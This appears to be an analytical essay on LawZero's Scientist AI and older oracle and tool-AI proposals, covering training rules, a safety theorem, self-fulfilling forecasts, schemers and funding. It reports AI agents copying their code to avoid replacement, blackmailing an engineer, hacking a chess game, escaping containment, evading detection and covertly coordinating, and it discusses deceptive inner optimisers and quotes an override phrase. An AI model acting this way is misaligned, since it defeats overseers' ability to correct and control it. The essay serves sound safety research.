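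A similar problem appears in the 2024 paper. As long as the records are accurate, no data can distinguish the theory that harm means actual harm from the theory that it means recorded harm. Bengio and colleagues suggest keeping both theories as credible and using the more alarming prediction. The guardrail can then block the first attempt to tamper with the records, provided the correct theory counts tampering as a harm.

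The clearest difference between BoMAI and Scientist AI is that BoMAI's reward depends on the operator's opinion, so it does best by being convincing, while training for Scientist AI never rewards an answer for convincing anyone. Cohen and colleagues accept that BoMAI has this incentive, and suggest that the operator could ask it in a later episode for the best argument against its earlier proposal. However, BoMAI's sealed room gives it a clear boundary that Scientist AI lacks, since people would use Scientist AI's answers as soon as it gave them.

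### A finished superintelligence in a box?

The older texts only partly support Bengio and colleagues' claim in the 2026 paper that those texts proposed containing a finished superintelligence instead of training a system without preferences.

The description fits the 2012 paper *Thinking inside the box* fairly well, because the danger in that paper comes from a superintelligence with "possibly flawed goals". But the paper also discusses remedies other than confinement, such as utility indifference, which changes the oracle's goals.

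The description also fits *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), in which Armstrong and O'Rorke assumed an oracle that gets its highest possible reward for escaping. They chose this pessimistic assumption because they wanted designs that would be safe even if it were true. In one design, the oracle can only choose from a short list of answers that people already believe to be safe. It might recommend the worst of 16 approved treatments, but it couldn't write a message persuading people to release it.

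BoMAI doesn't fit, because it starts out knowing almost nothing and learns inside the box. It does have a preference for reward, and its safety depends on that preference ending when the door opens. Karnofsky's tool doesn't fit either, since it was a program without goals. His complaint about the literature on oracles was nearly the same as that of Bengio and colleagues, but he had no method for training such a program. They add the training method and an argument that it is unlikely to produce preferences by accident.

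The 2025 paper called the design similar to earlier oracles because it was comparing what the systems do, and both only answer questions. The 2025 plan already required training to depend on a fixed set of data and not on events in the world, so what changed in 2026 was mainly the emphasis.

Even as a question-answering system, Scientist AI is more restricted than the oracle described in 2012, which could compose its own replies. The Predictor only gives probabilities for statements it did not write. The Explainer weakens this restriction because it writes statements in ordinary language, which users may see. The Predictor estimates the probability of each statement, but an explanation made up entirely of true statements can still mislead people by leaving out facts that point the other way.

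## Does Scientist AI answer the objections raised against oracles and tools?

Scientist AI has a good answer to the old objection that an oracle might give self-fulfilling answers. It does not stop people from building an agent around the Predictor, and Bengio and his co-authors accept this. The hardest objection to judge is that a goal-directed process could arise inside the Predictor during training. The 2026 paper includes a theorem about that danger, but its usefulness depends on two numbers that nobody has measured.

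### What the training must ignore

Under consequence-invariant training, developers may not reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of the real, predicted or hoped-for effects of its answers. Bengio and colleagues apply this rule to choosing between saved versions of a network as well as to training. Suppose a health service tries out two versions of a flu forecaster, and one is more accurate because its alarming forecasts send worried people to crowded clinics, where they catch flu. If the developers keep that version, they have unintentionally selected it for its influence. To follow the rule, they would have to choose between the versions using data collected before the trial.

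The Predictor still learns to predict consequences. Its training includes questions such as whether giving a certain answer will harm somebody, but it learns to estimate that probability correctly rather than to choose the least harmful answer. The guardrail is there to prevent harm. If developers later observe an answer's effects, they may add them to the training data for a new Predictor as one more record.

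The rule also forbids the loop that Gwern described at Google Maps, where a company keeps whichever version brings in more traffic. But a company that sold access to a Predictor would face the same commercial pressure, and the design cannot stop it from retiring versions its customers dislike.

Bengio and colleagues also express the rule mathematically, as a symmetry. Suppose a counter moves one step left or right every second, and people publish the Predictor's forecast of the probability that it will move right. This makes the counter move right with that probability, except that forecasts below 25% or above 75% have the same effect as those limits. Every forecast from 25% to 75% is therefore correct, and a Predictor with a hidden aim could choose among them to steer the counter. To bring the counter to +10, it would forecast 75% whenever the counter was to the left of +10, and 25% whenever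 it was to the right.

The starting assumptions don't distinguish left from right, so forecasts at opposite positions must mirror each other. If the forecast is 75% at −5, it must be 25% at +5. This rules out steering to +10, which needs 75% at both positions, but allows steering to 0, which needs 75% at −5 and 25% at +5.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They prove that the exact Bayesian posterior has the symmetry, but a half-trained network almost certainly won't, because its mistakes will be lopsided. They therefore ask only that the training process treat mirror-image Predictors alike, and concede that this is hard to check from a system's behaviour.

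### A bound on dangerous Predictors

Even if training never rewards harm, it might produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. The theorem puts an upper bound on the probability of this. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of some named harm by more than a limit the designers set, compared with never answering.

The theorem sorts all possible Predictors by their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the Bayesian posterior. Before training, the network is random, and at each level of loss some share of the random Predictors is dangerous. R is the largest of these shares. C is the largest factor by which training multiplies the share at any level. Then, at every step of training,

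P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R.

If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, then at each level of loss at most 1,000 in a billion of the trained Predictors are dangerous, or one in a million. The overall probability is an average over the levels, so it can't be more than one in a million either. If C is one billion, the bound is 1, which is no help because no probability is above 1.

The proof, which Bengio and colleagues call "algebraic", consists of this multiplication and averaging. The rest of the safety case is not proved in this way.

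| Premise or result | Status |
| --- | --- |
| The exact posterior has the required symmetry | Proved from the definitions |
| The probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R | Proved, if C is finite |
| R is small | Argued: serious harm takes many coordinated errors |
| C is small | Argued: training has no signal that favours harm |
| The Predictor comes close to the posterior | Assumed |
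| The posterior is safe behind its guardrail | Assumed |

To show why R should be small, Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. The chatbot might need to send 100 harmful replies to each of 100 healthy users to do them severe harm, and the Predictor would have to wrongly approve all 10,000. If 1% of Predictors would make any given one of these mistakes, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all of them would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

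They offer this figure only to give a sense of scale. It is probably far too optimistic, because a neural network's mistakes tend to have common causes. A general tendency to underrate psychological harm could produce all 10,000 mistakes at once. If one in a thousand random Predictors at some level of loss had that tendency, R could be as high as one in a thousand.

One fault of this kind looks especially easy to fall into, because an untrained network may return about 50% for every question. The guardrail compares the risk if a reply is sent with the risk if it is not. Both estimates would be about 50%, so the guardrail would block nothing. If the chatbot were manipulative, its users could be harmed without any coordination among the Predictor's errors. Training would soon move the network away from that state, but R is the largest share at any level of loss, including levels that training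 passes almost immediately. An appendix to the paper reduces this problem by giving a separate bound for each level. Limiting the total risk instead of the increase would also help, since the same network would then block everything.

The case for a small C is that being dangerous doesn't lower a Predictor's training loss. Training can multiply a tiny share by an enormous factor when it rewards a trait directly. For example, a random network practically never writes a page of grammatical English, but a trained language model nearly always does, because training rewards grammar. Bengio and colleagues argue that training could favour dangerous Predictors only if danger happened to go along with something that training does reward. This is plausible, but nobody knows how strong such an accidental link could be.

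One proposed test is to train many Predictors and search for dangerous ones. Finding many at one level of loss would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would prove little. Even if 3,000 independently trained Predictors all turned out to be safe, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one in 1,000 is dangerous.

A simpler result does not depend on the argument about C. As computing power grows without limit, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so if the posterior is safe behind its guardrail, the Predictor eventually will be too. The theorem matters because this result gives little assurance about the imperfect Predictors people would use today.

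### Forecasts that make themselves true

Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing this month if nobody publishes a forecast. Depositors ignore any forecast up to 20%, but a higher one makes them withdraw their money, and the bank then has a 99% chance of failing. Forecasts of 5% and 99% would therefore both be correct. Under the scoring rule from the weather example, −ln p, the average penalty is 0.20 for the first and 0.06 for the second. A forecaster trained on the results of its published forecasts would get a lower average penalty by forecasting 99% and causing the run.

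Armstrong and O'Rorke designed their counterfactual oracle in 2017 to remove this incentive. Perhaps once in 100 questions, a random event hides the oracle's answer from everyone, and an automatic system later rewards the oracle for accuracy. Otherwise, people read the answer and the oracle gets no reward. Since only unread answers can earn a reward, the best forecast is the bank's chance of failing when nobody reads the forecast, which is 5%.

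In one test of the idea, a small neural network predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned to predict almost perfectly what companies would earn if no forecast were published, so for a company that would have earned 6, it forecast 6. But publishing that forecast raised the profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. Only a forecast of 10.5 would have come true, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

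The counterfactual oracle therefore avoids this incentive, but its predictions are often wrong about what will actually happen. For some purposes that is an advantage. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future dangers want to use the forecast to prevent them, which would make the forecast false.

The design also has practical drawbacks. The oracle learns only from the hidden answers, and somebody has to arrange a fair test each time. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, people have to try the treatment even though they never saw the answer. They also must not ask a second oracle the same question and publish its answer, because the first oracle's best forecast would then depend on the second's. The 2021 paper proposes a version that hides answers only in the model the system uses for planning, so nobody has to discard a real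 answer.

Bengio and his co-authors adopted a similar remedy in their 2025 paper. They would ask the AI for the probability of an event in a hypothetical world where its answer has no effect, for example because somebody deletes the answer immediately. They warned that if the hypothetical contradicts what the system knows, the probability is undefined and any number counts as correct. One critic of the paper thought the method would also fail if AI systems colluded, since each could give answers that helped the others.

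The 2026 design deals with the problem more directly. For each possible forecast, such as 5%, 30% or 99%, the Predictor separately estimates how likely the bank is to fail if that forecast is published. The scaffolding then looks for forecasts that would be correct once published. Here it finds 5% and 99%, and chooses between them by a written rule, such as picking the one that leads to less harm. This is a good answer to the objection. Somebody still has to decide how to choose between two self-fulfilling forecasts, but that decision is now in code that people can read and change rather than in a trained network.

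Sometimes no forecast would be correct. Suppose a bank has an 80% risk of failing, but the government rescues any bank whose published risk is 50% or more, which cuts the risk to 2%. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the scaffolding could publish the forecast that comes closest to being true. Here that would be just under 50%, which is about 30 points too low, whereas 50% would be 48 points too high. But a forecast below 50% wouldn't trigger a rescue, so the bank would probably fail. The guardrail wouldn't block this forecast, because the risk would also be 80% if nothing were published. Under a rule that put safety first, the scaffolding would publish 50% and the government would rescue the bank. The paper allows rules of that kind, so whether the bank is rescued depends on which rule the designers choose.

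The method also needs accurate answers about forecasts that nobody publishes. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), an overview from LawZero, describes this as an open problem. The bank's depositors see at most one forecast each month, so the records never show how they would have reacted to a different one. The July 2026 paper suggests staging small examples and adding the results to the training data.

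### When people supply the goal

Tallinn's "master" program, which would repeatedly query an oracle about what to do next, is as easy to write for Scientist AI as for any other oracle. Bengio and colleagues say that a system built around the Predictor may be an agent even if the Predictor is not, and that their guarantees don't prevent this.

A commenter on the online summary of the 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues thought the paper drew too sharp a line between goal-directed systems, such as a chess program, and ordinary classifiers. The commenter argued that one could easily train a classifier to sort chess moves by quality, then add a few lines of code to play the best-rated move each turn. The network would be the same in either case, and only the label on its outputs would change, from "classifications" to "moves".

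The main defence came from a commenter who seems to have been involved in the paper, since they begin by saying that their arguments represent Bengio's views more than their own. The commenter compares how an agent and an oracle choose their outputs. Suppose engineers ask an agent whether a bridge will hold, and the agent's goal is to get the bridge closed. It will tell them the bridge is weak if they usually follow its advice, or sound if they usually do the opposite. An oracle that works as intended gives the same probability in both cases, so the engineers keep control over what happens next.

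This is a good reason to think that acting on an oracle's answers doesn't turn the oracle into an agent, but the whole arrangement could still be unsafe. The defender agreed that scaffolding with a feedback loop could easily produce dangerous agency, though they were much less worried about asking an oracle for a plan. Another commenter replied that many people would use the answers in the most obvious way, for instance by asking for a robot's code and then installing it.

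A comment on a LessWrong essay about oracles, *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, describes a very simple way to build such an agent. The method amounts to Karnofsky's 2011 program, with an oracle making the predictions and people carrying out the best action.

Restricting the questions may not help much. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest letting the public ask only about facts and not about how agents behave, so that nobody could ask what an expert chemist would do to make LSD. But Karnofsky's program needs only questions about what will happen if somebody takes a certain action, not about how an agent would behave. Fornasiere and colleagues would also use another copy of the system to filter out harmful questions, and most of the protection would have to come from that filter.

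The 2026 paper allows agents, but proposes putting any goals into scaffolding that people can inspect and using the Predictor as a guardrail that checks each action. This improves on an agent whose goals are hidden in a trained network. But people can write down a bad goal, and the guardrail then has to catch every harmful step the scaffolding takes to reach it.

One commenter on the 2025 paper expected a less agent-like system to need more computing power to reach the same ability, such as being able to cure cancer. If more computing power makes hidden agency more likely, the safer training could lose some of its benefit. The commenter thought it might take experiments to find out which effect was larger.

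### Goals that arise during training

Bostrom's argument about tools applies to a neural network if training has made it an inner optimiser, meaning that it runs its own search for ways to reach some goal. Evan Hubinger and colleagues analysed the danger from such networks in 2019.

The LessWrong essay gives a reason to expect an inner optimiser in a very capable predictor. Such a system makes thousands of small decisions a second about which inputs matter and what to calculate next, and training has shaped those decisions to improve its forecasts. If it became able to break into other computers for more processing power, doing so would be a natural extension of those decisions. Training on fixed data wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because the system could work out how to affect the world without having practised.

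A commenter objected that the essay starts with a perfect schemer and never explains how training would produce one. Networks improve by small steps, the commenter argued, so an imperfect schemer would have to come first. It would sometimes mistake training for real use and give a less accurate forecast designed to change the world, and training would then weaken whatever had caused the mistake. The commenter added that nobody expects a network to behave during training and then crash, or show a picture of a paperclip, as soon as people use it, and saw no more reason to expect a schemer.

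The essay's author replied that a system might forecast normally while it was too weak to do anything else, and begin deceiving people only once it understood its situation. Throughout training, it would look the same as a harmless system. The commenter's argument seems stronger for a network that develops gradually, but it depends on the deceptive system making mistakes while they are still visible.

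Bengio and colleagues reply to this objection with their theorem. They argue that, whatever goes on inside the network, it can do serious harm only through a coordinated pattern of wrong answers, and that such patterns are rare at every level of loss. They also require the training to include a minimum share of the questions the guardrail would ask, so that false reassurances raise the loss. If only a tiny fraction of the answers to those questions mattered, though, the increase could be too small to notice. The theorem also doesn't settle the argument in the comments over whether training favours schemers, as the essay suggests, or removes them, as the commenter suggests, because that argument is about C.

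Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center, argued in 2016 that agents could influence even a perfect version of Solomonoff's predictor.

1. The predictor considers every program, including short ones that describe whole universes with simple laws.
2. Intelligent beings could evolve in some of those universes and work out that people elsewhere rely on such a predictor.
3. They could arrange for part of their universe to reproduce the data those people have seen. Their program would then predict well and keep its weight.
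4. When an important decision came up, they could change the output to suit themselves.

If the agents' program were shorter than the best ordinary explanation of the data, it would have more weight. The 2025 reply, that "agentic instructions" make a theory longer and so less probable, doesn't cover this case, because the agents evolve from short laws and don't have to be added. Better training wouldn't help either, since the fault would be in the posterior that the Predictor is trained to match.

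In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues answer a worry similar to Christiano's, though they don't discuss his argument by name. They say that a posterior can include a theory about a malicious agent without itself being a malicious agent. If such a theory became dominant, people could discover it by asking the Predictor to explain the data. The theory would also predict the agent's crimes, which would make the guardrail stricter.

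This works for an agent that is part of the world the theory describes, such as a thief planning a burglary. But Christiano's agents control what their theory predicts, and could make it predict that nothing bad will happen. The theorem would not reveal the problem, because it uses the posterior itself to classify Predictors as dangerous. The cautious guardrail from the 2024 paper would be a better defence, since the agents couldn't use their theory to hide a harm that some other credible theory predicts.

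The danger seems remote for a real system. Simulating a universe until intelligent life evolves would take vastly more computing power than any network has, and Bengio and his co-authors expect limited computing power to favour theories that take little computation to use. Even so, the argument shows that a prediction method's lack of goals does not guarantee that its predictions will be harmless.

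### What the Predictor knows and what it reports

Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a related problem in 2021, which they called "eliciting latent knowledge". Suppose a camera watches a diamond in a vault, and a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the lens. An AI system may have worked out what happened. But if it was trained on people's answers about whether the diamond is there, it may have learned to report what a person looking at the picture would think instead of what is true. The two answers are the same whenever people are right, so we can't tell from those examples which one the system has learned to give.

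Scientist AI would treat the diamond much like the herbal supplement. It would keep the statement "the diamond is in the vault" separate from the record of what the camera showed, and the Explainer could propose another explanation of the picture, such as "somebody put a photograph in front of the lens". Training penalises inconsistent probabilities, so a false reassurance about the diamond would require false answers to many other questions as well.

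That would make some kinds of dishonesty harder, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it solves only part of the problem. A network might contain information that it can't express in words, and the Explainer's output would never include it. They argue that the theorem doesn't need a full solution, because an answer that leaves out such information still departs from the posterior, and dangerous departures have to be coordinated.

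A more basic difficulty is that the system may not learn the ordinary meaning of a sentence. It could take "the diamond is in the vault" to mean "anyone who investigates will conclude that the diamond is in the vault". Bengio and colleagues expect the system to learn the ordinary meaning because it explains more with fewer assumptions. One fact about the diamond accounts for the picture, the reading on a scale and the guard's report. They treat this as a premise for experiments to test. It is most doubtful where a thief has fooled every instrument and every person, because the data then fit both meanings equally well. People would also most need the right answer in those cases.

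### What the 2026 paper leaves open

Bengio and colleagues list several dangers that their safety argument doesn't cover.

- Misuse: somebody could use an accurate Predictor to help design a weapon.
- Honest mistakes: if the data contain no sign that a drug is dangerous, even the exact posterior will miss the danger. The theorem measures risk by the posterior, so it would still count the Predictor as safe.
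- Agents and groups: the guarantee is for a single Predictor. It doesn't cover agents built on top of one, or several Predictors that interact.
- Rigged inputs: a person who chose the data or the starting assumptions in order to steer the posterior could produce a harmful Predictor through perfectly correct training.
- Hostile questions: if a web page contains the words "ignore previous instructions", contextualization should turn them into a record that somebody wrote them. This is a reason to expect some protection, but Bengio and colleagues have not proved that it works.
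- The definition of harm: designers have to name the event they want to avoid. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition able to withstand determined attempts to exploit it would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They need less than that, because they use the definition only in the guardrail and the analysis, and never as a goal for the Predictor.

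## Why did these proposals gain support after 2022, and who made them?

Guaranteed-safe AI and Scientist AI gained support as language models learned a great deal by prediction, AI agents began to misbehave outside experiments, and well-known researchers came to expect powerful AI within years. The success of language models strengthened the proposals' technical case the most. The agents' misbehaviour is better evidence for Bengio's diagnosis than for his remedy. The expectation that powerful AI will arrive soon makes safety research more urgent but doesn't show which research will work. Many of the people behind the proposals had discussed the same problems before 2015, and one of them now helps fund the work.

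### What language models changed

Karnofsky's tool depended on a prediction step that nobody knew how to build in 2011. He expected it to come from copying how the brain predicts, but it came from training networks on text. In September 2026 Bengio explained in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that developers train today's leading models in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the models learn to imitate what people have written, along with related pictures and videos. They see most of their data at this stage and, by his account, finish it knowing more than any individual person. In the second, developers train them by reward.

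A system can acquire broad knowledge without anyone rewarding it for acting. This was in doubt before 2015, and Yudkowsky had argued that an AI needs goals even to choose what to learn. But language models learn a great deal from pretraining text they don't choose.

The evidence is weaker for reasoning. Bengio describes three ways developers use reward after pretraining. They reward a model for thinking privately before it answers problems with checkable answers. They also reward it for completing tasks in the outside world, for example with software tools. Finally, they reward it for answers that human raters approve of, or that other AI systems predict they would approve of.

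Scientist AI has a rule against rewarding a system for the effects its answers have once deployed. The rule seems to allow rewards for correct answers, because the solution to an equation doesn't depend on what anyone does with it. It excludes rewards for approval and for getting things done in the world, and nobody has shown that a system can match the best current models without those rewards.

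Pretraining also teaches a model to imitate people, including their goals, whereas Scientist AI has to estimate what is true. When Bengio launched LawZero, he compared the system he wanted to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one (*Introducing LawZero*). Contextualization would turn an imitator into something like the psychologist, but he and his colleagues have not yet published an algorithm for it. Language models are good evidence that prediction can produce knowledge, but not that it can produce a disinterested scientist.

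Guaranteed-safe AI instead needed language models to make proofs easier to produce. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro replied to the objection that automatic verification was decades away by saying that most AI researchers had recently thought the same about what GPT-4 could do. That argument is weak, since people can be wrong about one technology and right about another, but the forecast was good. Within three years an ordinary coding agent had proved thousands of lemmas in the Iris library. There has been no similar advance in writing world models.

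### Agents that broke the rules

The examples Bengio gave in June 2025 came mostly from experiments. One model learned that its developers were about to replace it, and secretly copied its code into the system where the new version would run. Anthropic's Claude 4 could choose to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Another model hacked the computer to win a chess game it was losing. In an early 2026 interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he said a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year".

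More serious incidents followed, including one that involved OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Bengio's September post links to OpenAI's account of it and to an investigation by METR. He writes that in the incidents of those months, agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated towards goals that nobody had given them, such as launching cyberattacks.

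Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, reported another incident, which he considered less severe. Researchers found 18,000 posts on a German message board from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents' job was to retrieve information from the web, and they were using the board to communicate.

There are also signs that misbehaviour has become more common. Common Dreams reported on a study by Britain's Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which collected thousands of cases that users had described on X. Users reported agents misbehaving in ways such as lying and disobeying commands nearly five times as often as they had the previous October. Some of that increase could come from more people using agents or posting about them.

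According to Bengio, a system trained by reward goes on behaving as if rewards were still coming. Suppose training scores an agent on how many tasks it completes. If it has 50 tasks ahead and a 20% chance that its developers will replace it before it starts, it will complete 40 on average. Removing that risk raises the average to 50, whatever the tasks are, so training may favour self-preservation even though nobody asked for it. Agents with overlapping goals can gain from communicating for much the same reason. If training scores each task separately, an agent gains nothing from surviving to do the next one. Cohen's sealed room relies on this principle.

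This explanation fits the incidents, and it fits Omohundro's 2008 argument that almost any goal gives an AI reasons to resist shutdown. But Bengio presents it as a hypothesis, along with a second one: a model could learn self-preservation by imitation, before receiving any reward, because it is a common theme in human writing. If reward is the main cause, taking it out of training should remove most of the problem, but if imitation is, the solution would depend on contextualization. The incidents alone can't show which explanation is right, because the agents involved had been trained by both imitation and reward. Researchers would have to compare models before and after each kind of training by reward.

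When an agent breaks out of its container, supporters of guaranteed-safe AI can cite this as a reason to prove that containers work, and ARIA now funds something close to that. The message board is a harder case because agents that post on a public website may not be exploiting any fault in the software. A proof would prevent this only if someone had thought to forbid it in the specification.

The incidents also came too late to have prompted the proposals, since early versions of both were in print by 2023. The incidents probably did affect funding. LawZero cited the experiments when it was founded, and it cited "recent incidents of systems crossing safety boundaries" when it announced its largest funding.

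### Forecasts and urgency

Tegmark and Omohundro opened their 2023 paper with forecasts from Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. In a few years, the median predicted date for human-level AI had moved from many decades away to 2027 or 2032, depending on the definition. They also cited an estimate that the world would spend less than $150 million on AI safety research that year, compared with $63 billion on cosmetic surgery.

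Bengio changed his mind at about the same time. In his 2025 talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said that ChatGPT had made him realise things were moving much faster than he and his colleagues had anticipated. He was the lead signatory of an open letter asking companies to pause the training of powerful models for six months, but they didn't. *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* (Goldman, 2026) reported that he had felt "desperate" in this period because he had no idea how to solve the problem.

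Expecting powerful AI soon is a reason to act, but not a reason to choose proofs or prediction in particular. It can even count against both, because nobody has yet written the kind of world model guaranteed-safe AI needs or trained a full Scientist AI. Bengio told Goldman he was increasingly confident that his approach could work in "a reasonable number of years", before agents become powerful enough for misalignment to do terrible damage. Dalrymple looked at similar trends and concluded that even five years would be too long for his own plan. Either could be right about his own proposal, but neither can reliably predict how many years remain.

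### LawZero's money

Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal on 3 June 2025 with just over 15 researchers. Mila, the research institute he founded, had incubated it. LawZero (2025) said it chose to be a non-profit to insulate itself from "market and government pressures".

LawZero started with US$30 million according to Hemmadi (2025), in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*, or $40 million according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in Canada in November 2026. The second figure is probably in Canadian dollars, which would make the two nearly equal. In August 2025 the Gates Foundation added a grant of undisclosed size, and LawZero (2025) put the total raised at over US$35 million. The chip company NVIDIA donated computing resources in July 2026.

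The largest sum came on 16 September 2026, when LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. A report by the Polish broadcaster TVN24, *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*, gives the split as C$150 million from Canada and €100 million, or more than C$160 million, from Germany, which together slightly exceed the announced maximum. The commitment is more than twice the £59 million that ARIA set aside for Safeguarded AI. LawZero plans to spend it on more researchers, an office in Berlin and its own computing infrastructure in Canada.

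The ministers who announced the money cited safety, but they talked at least as much about jobs and not depending on other countries for AI. The Canadian industry minister, for instance, praised LawZero for building domestic capacity. These are legitimate reasons for public spending, but they would apply to almost any promising AI laboratory in Montreal, so the size of the commitment is poor evidence that Scientist AI will work. LawZero now describes itself on its website as insulated from market pressures and no longer mentions pressure from governments.

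LawZero also makes stronger claims on its website than its researchers make in their paper, saying that Scientist AI eliminates "the risks caused by misalignment". But in a press release about the paper, LawZero (2026) called the argument a formal case that rests on assumptions and gives no absolute guarantee. The release describes the theorem more accurately, since nobody has measured either of the numbers in it.

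Bengio doesn't think a technical solution is enough by itself. He told Goldman that even a safe method could become "a tool of domination" in the wrong hands. Karnofsky had similarly worried more about the person using a tool AI than about the tool. Bengio's answer is a board that will help decide whom LawZero works with and how it shares its research. Its members include the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The board can't control what others do with a method once LawZero has published it.

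### From replacing agents to checking them

In 2023 Bengio presented AI scientists mainly as an alternative to agents. By the time he launched LawZero, he was also presenting Scientist AI as a way to check agents. Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Launches Research Group to Help Build Safer Agents* (2025) described it only as a guardrail for agents. In *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, Patriquin (2026) reported that LawZero's immediate goal was a tool that could be attached to existing commercial models. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant.

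LawZero now expects to check other people's agents, but it hasn't dropped its other aims. It still hopes that Scientist AI will propose hypotheses for researchers, and one of its vice-presidents told Patriquin that it might eventually build a complete alternative to ChatGPT or Claude. Although LawZero began with a warning about agents, it is also studying how to build safer ones on top of the Predictor. Bengio had named this as a later aim in his launch post.

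This change helps with the objection that agents outcompete tools. Agents now do much of the work in software and research, so people would have to give up something they already use to switch to a system that only answers questions. They can keep using agents if the system is a guardrail. The change also removes one of the conditions Tallinn set in 2011, that the first human-level AI would have to be a tool.

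The guardrail also avoids the delay Gwern described, in which human review takes up a growing share of the total time as computers get faster. If a decision takes 36 seconds of computing and the guardrail takes another 36, the check doubles the total time, but both steps get faster as computers do.

False alarms could be a bigger problem. If a guardrail wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions, an agent that needs 200 actions to finish a job has only about a 13% chance of finishing without an interruption (0.99 to the power of 200). At a rate of 0.01%, the chance is 98%. As agents take on longer jobs, a guardrail has to become more accurate to remain tolerable, and its owners will be tempted to raise the threshold at which it blocks an action. The message board is an example of the opposite problem, missed harm, because a guardrail that looked at 18,000 posts one at a time might find nothing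 harmful in any of them.

LawZero still faces competitive pressure, because its guardrail has to keep up with the agents it is meant to check. TRT World reported that under Bengio's plan, LawZero would first demonstrate the method using open-source models, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading systems. The September funding is a start, but LawZero had only about 40 employees in July 2026. OpenAI, one of the companies whose agents it hopes to check, had been valued at US$852 billion that March.

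If the first guardrail is a fine-tuned language model, as Bengio and colleagues planned in 2025, it will lack the feature that makes Scientist AI distinctive. Such a model has already learned to imitate people, so the argument about consequence-invariant training wouldn't apply to it. It might still be a good guardrail, but its makers would have to show that by testing, as other developers do.

A guardrail also helps only if someone wants to use it. Patriquin reports that major insurers have been reluctant to cover losses caused by AI, which gives companies that use agents some reason to want one. A laboratory that uses agents for its own research is under less pressure and may care more about speed. The guardrail therefore addresses Gwern's claim that people will prefer agents, but not the claim that people will cut back on checking when it slows them down. LawZero would need help from insurers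 or the law to address that second problem.

### The same people

Omohundro is the most direct link between the two periods. The 2023 paper grew out of an earlier paper of his, and he helped define guaranteed-safe AI in 2024. In their Scientist AI proposal, Bengio and colleagues also cite his work on the drives of AI systems when they explain why they want a Predictor with no goals.

Tegmark and Russell worked on both the 2015 research agenda and the 2024 paper. Tegmark and Omohundro credit Russell with making a strong case for proof-carrying code. In 2024 Russell also published an article in *Science* on regulating advanced agents, with co-authors including Bengio and Michael Cohen. Cohen joined this work later than the others, and his 2019 sealed-room agent connects the oracle research to Scientist AI.

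Tallinn's support is the most surprising, because he gave tool AI very little chance of success in 2011, yet LawZero named him among its first donors in 2025. His donation doesn't show whether he changed his mind, thinks the training method or the guardrail makes Scientist AI a different proposal, or just considers it a long shot worth funding.

Tallinn gives through donor-advised funds, including one at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. These are accounts at a charity, and the account holder recommends where the money should go. At its launch LawZero listed Tallinn and the foundation as separate donors, but in September 2026 it described his support as coming "via" the foundation, so the two names may partly refer to the same money. Longterm Wiki lists Tallinn and Tegmark as founders of the Future of Life Institute, another of LawZero's donors.

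Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky co-founded, also supported LawZero from the start. LawZero still lists it as a funder under its new name, Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky, who proposed tool AI, and the person who argued against him on that call are therefore both connected to the funding of tool AI's closest successor, though Karnofsky did not necessarily choose the grant.

The two proposals also share a funder. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues thank ARIA, the agency that paid for Safeguarded AI, along with the Future of Life Institute and Coefficient Giving. Given this overlap, agreement among these people and organisations is weaker evidence than if they had reached their views independently. Bengio is the main exception, because he says he began to understand the possibility of catastrophic risk only after ChatGPT appeared. He also brought in supporters who had no part in the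 earlier argument, including two governments.

### What the papers cite

The papers' reference lists give a rough idea of how much their authors drew on older work. Each entry counts once, and it counts as old if the year printed in it is 2014 or earlier.

By this rule, four of the 95 entries in Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 paper are old works: a 1951 text by Turing, an article by Necula on proof-carrying code, a book on formal methods in industry, and an earlier paper by Omohundro. The rule undercounts because many entries are web pages dated by when they were accessed. John von Neumann's 1952 lectures, for example, are listed under 2023. Three such entries have an earlier date in their web address, and counting them would bring the total to seven. A quarter of the list is Wikipedia articles, and seL4 appears only as a website.

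The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues cites about 60 works, ten of them old. Most of the ten are about causation, statistics or psychology. Only two are about the dangers of advanced AI, *Thinking inside the box* and a paper by Bostrom on the motives of artificial agents, both from 2012. Omohundro's work on AI drives would be a third, but Bengio and colleagues cite a 2018 reprint of it.

The 2024 and 2025 papers refer to earlier work more explicitly than the 2026 paper. The 2024 paper names the General Problem Solver, and the 2025 paper names earlier oracles and Solomonoff. The 2026 paper doesn't cite Solomonoff.

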